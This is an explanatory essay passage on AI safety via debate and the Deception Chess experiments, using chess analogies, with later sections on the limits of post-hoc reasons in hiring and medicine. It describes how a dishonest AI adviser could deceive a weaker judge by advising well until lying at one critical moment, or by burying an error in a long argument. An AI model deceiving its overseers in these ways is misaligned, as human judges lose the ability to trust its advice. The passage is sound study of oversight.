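In a post-mortem, a weaker player listening to an explanation doesn't have to find its flaws alone, because the explainer's opponent will look for them too. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed something similar for machines in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems defend different answers to a question and take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which gave more true, useful information. A system earns its reward by winning, so it gains from exposing the other's errors. The proposal depends on the hope that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

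Debate could greatly reduce how much the judge has to check. A complete proof that White wins has to answer every defence, but in a debate, Black's side picks the reply it considers most damaging each time, so the judge follows only one line. Irving and his co-authors showed that a judge who can only check short arguments could in principle settle much harder questions with two perfect debaters than with a single adviser. These questions include who wins many board games of limited length. In a test on images of handwritten digits, a program that saw only six pixels of each image identified 59.4 per cent of the digits without debate and 88.9 per cent when two debaters chose the pixels.

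Experiments with people have given mixed results. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short written debates did not help people answer hard questions about a text. Michael and colleagues (2023) used human debaters who could read a story that the judge couldn't. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 74 per cent after hearing from one adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters, and human judges were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without debate. In the last two studies, debaters could show the judge verified quotations from the story, much as a chess player can point to pieces on the board.

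Kenton and colleagues (2024), who also used language models as judges, found that debate beat a single adviser on every kind of task they tried. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate helped mainly when the debaters had information the judge lacked. Barnes and Christiano (2020) described another weakness. A dishonest debater can make a long argument that contains an error somewhere, and the honest debater may know the conclusion is wrong but be unable to find the error, much as a chess player may distrust a sacrifice but be unable to refute it.

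Deception Chess tests a harder version of the judge's problem. In 2023, Zane, a member of the online forum LessWrong, organised games based on a suggestion by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. A weak player faces a stronger opponent, helped by several advisers who are stronger still, but some of them secretly try to make the player lose. The aim was to learn whether people could use advice from AI systems smarter than themselves without knowing which systems were honest.

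The participants played too few games to show how often lying works, but it could work because a dishonest adviser can recommend good moves for most of the game and lie only at one critical moment. Even then, the adviser can give a line in which every move is correct and lie only about which side stands better at the end. The honest adviser may be able to offer only a different judgement in response. In a post-mortem, the players could keep moving the pieces until the answer became obvious, but during a game the weak player has to choose before anyone can show who was right.

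Even a perfect debate would test only whether the answer is right. Ben could defend Nf7+ against any opponent by showing that it wins the queen, and he would deserve to win, but the judge would learn nothing about his habit. Contesting reasons therefore addresses bad justifications directly but unfaithful explanations only indirectly.

### Where chess stops being a guide

Chess makes post-hoc reasons unusually safe to accept. Even if a player's reason for a move is nonsense, an engine can confirm that the move is good. In most problems, as The Gradient points out, people have neither full information nor a nearly infallible adviser. When Herbert rejects April, nobody finds out how well she would have done the job. The company sees only the work of the people it hired, so even after years of results it may not learn that the program was wrong about the people it turned down.

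Every chess position also has a complete list of legal moves. A player may overlook the best one, but anyone can go through the list later and find it. Herbert could advertise the job again, divide it between two people or train someone who already works there, and no list could include every such option. In a debate, an opponent can attack the options already put forward, but debaters arguing over whether April is the fourth-best candidate may never ask whether the job description was sensible.

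In chess, the rules also settle what counts as success. A player may need a win in one game and only a draw in another, but nobody disputes which result occurred. A seriously ill patient, however, may have to choose between a treatment that could add years of life and one that lets them keep enjoying meals with their family. Two doctors can agree on every medical fact and still recommend different treatments, and someone judging between them may favour one only because they share that doctor's priorities. A machine's recommendation also depends on how these priorities are weighed, even if its explanation doesn't mention them.

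These differences weaken the case for accepting post-hoc reasons outside chess. Someone who can check a decision independently often doesn't need to know its actual basis, but when they can't check it, they need to know more about which facts the machine used and what its objective was. A reason composed afterwards may be wrong about both.
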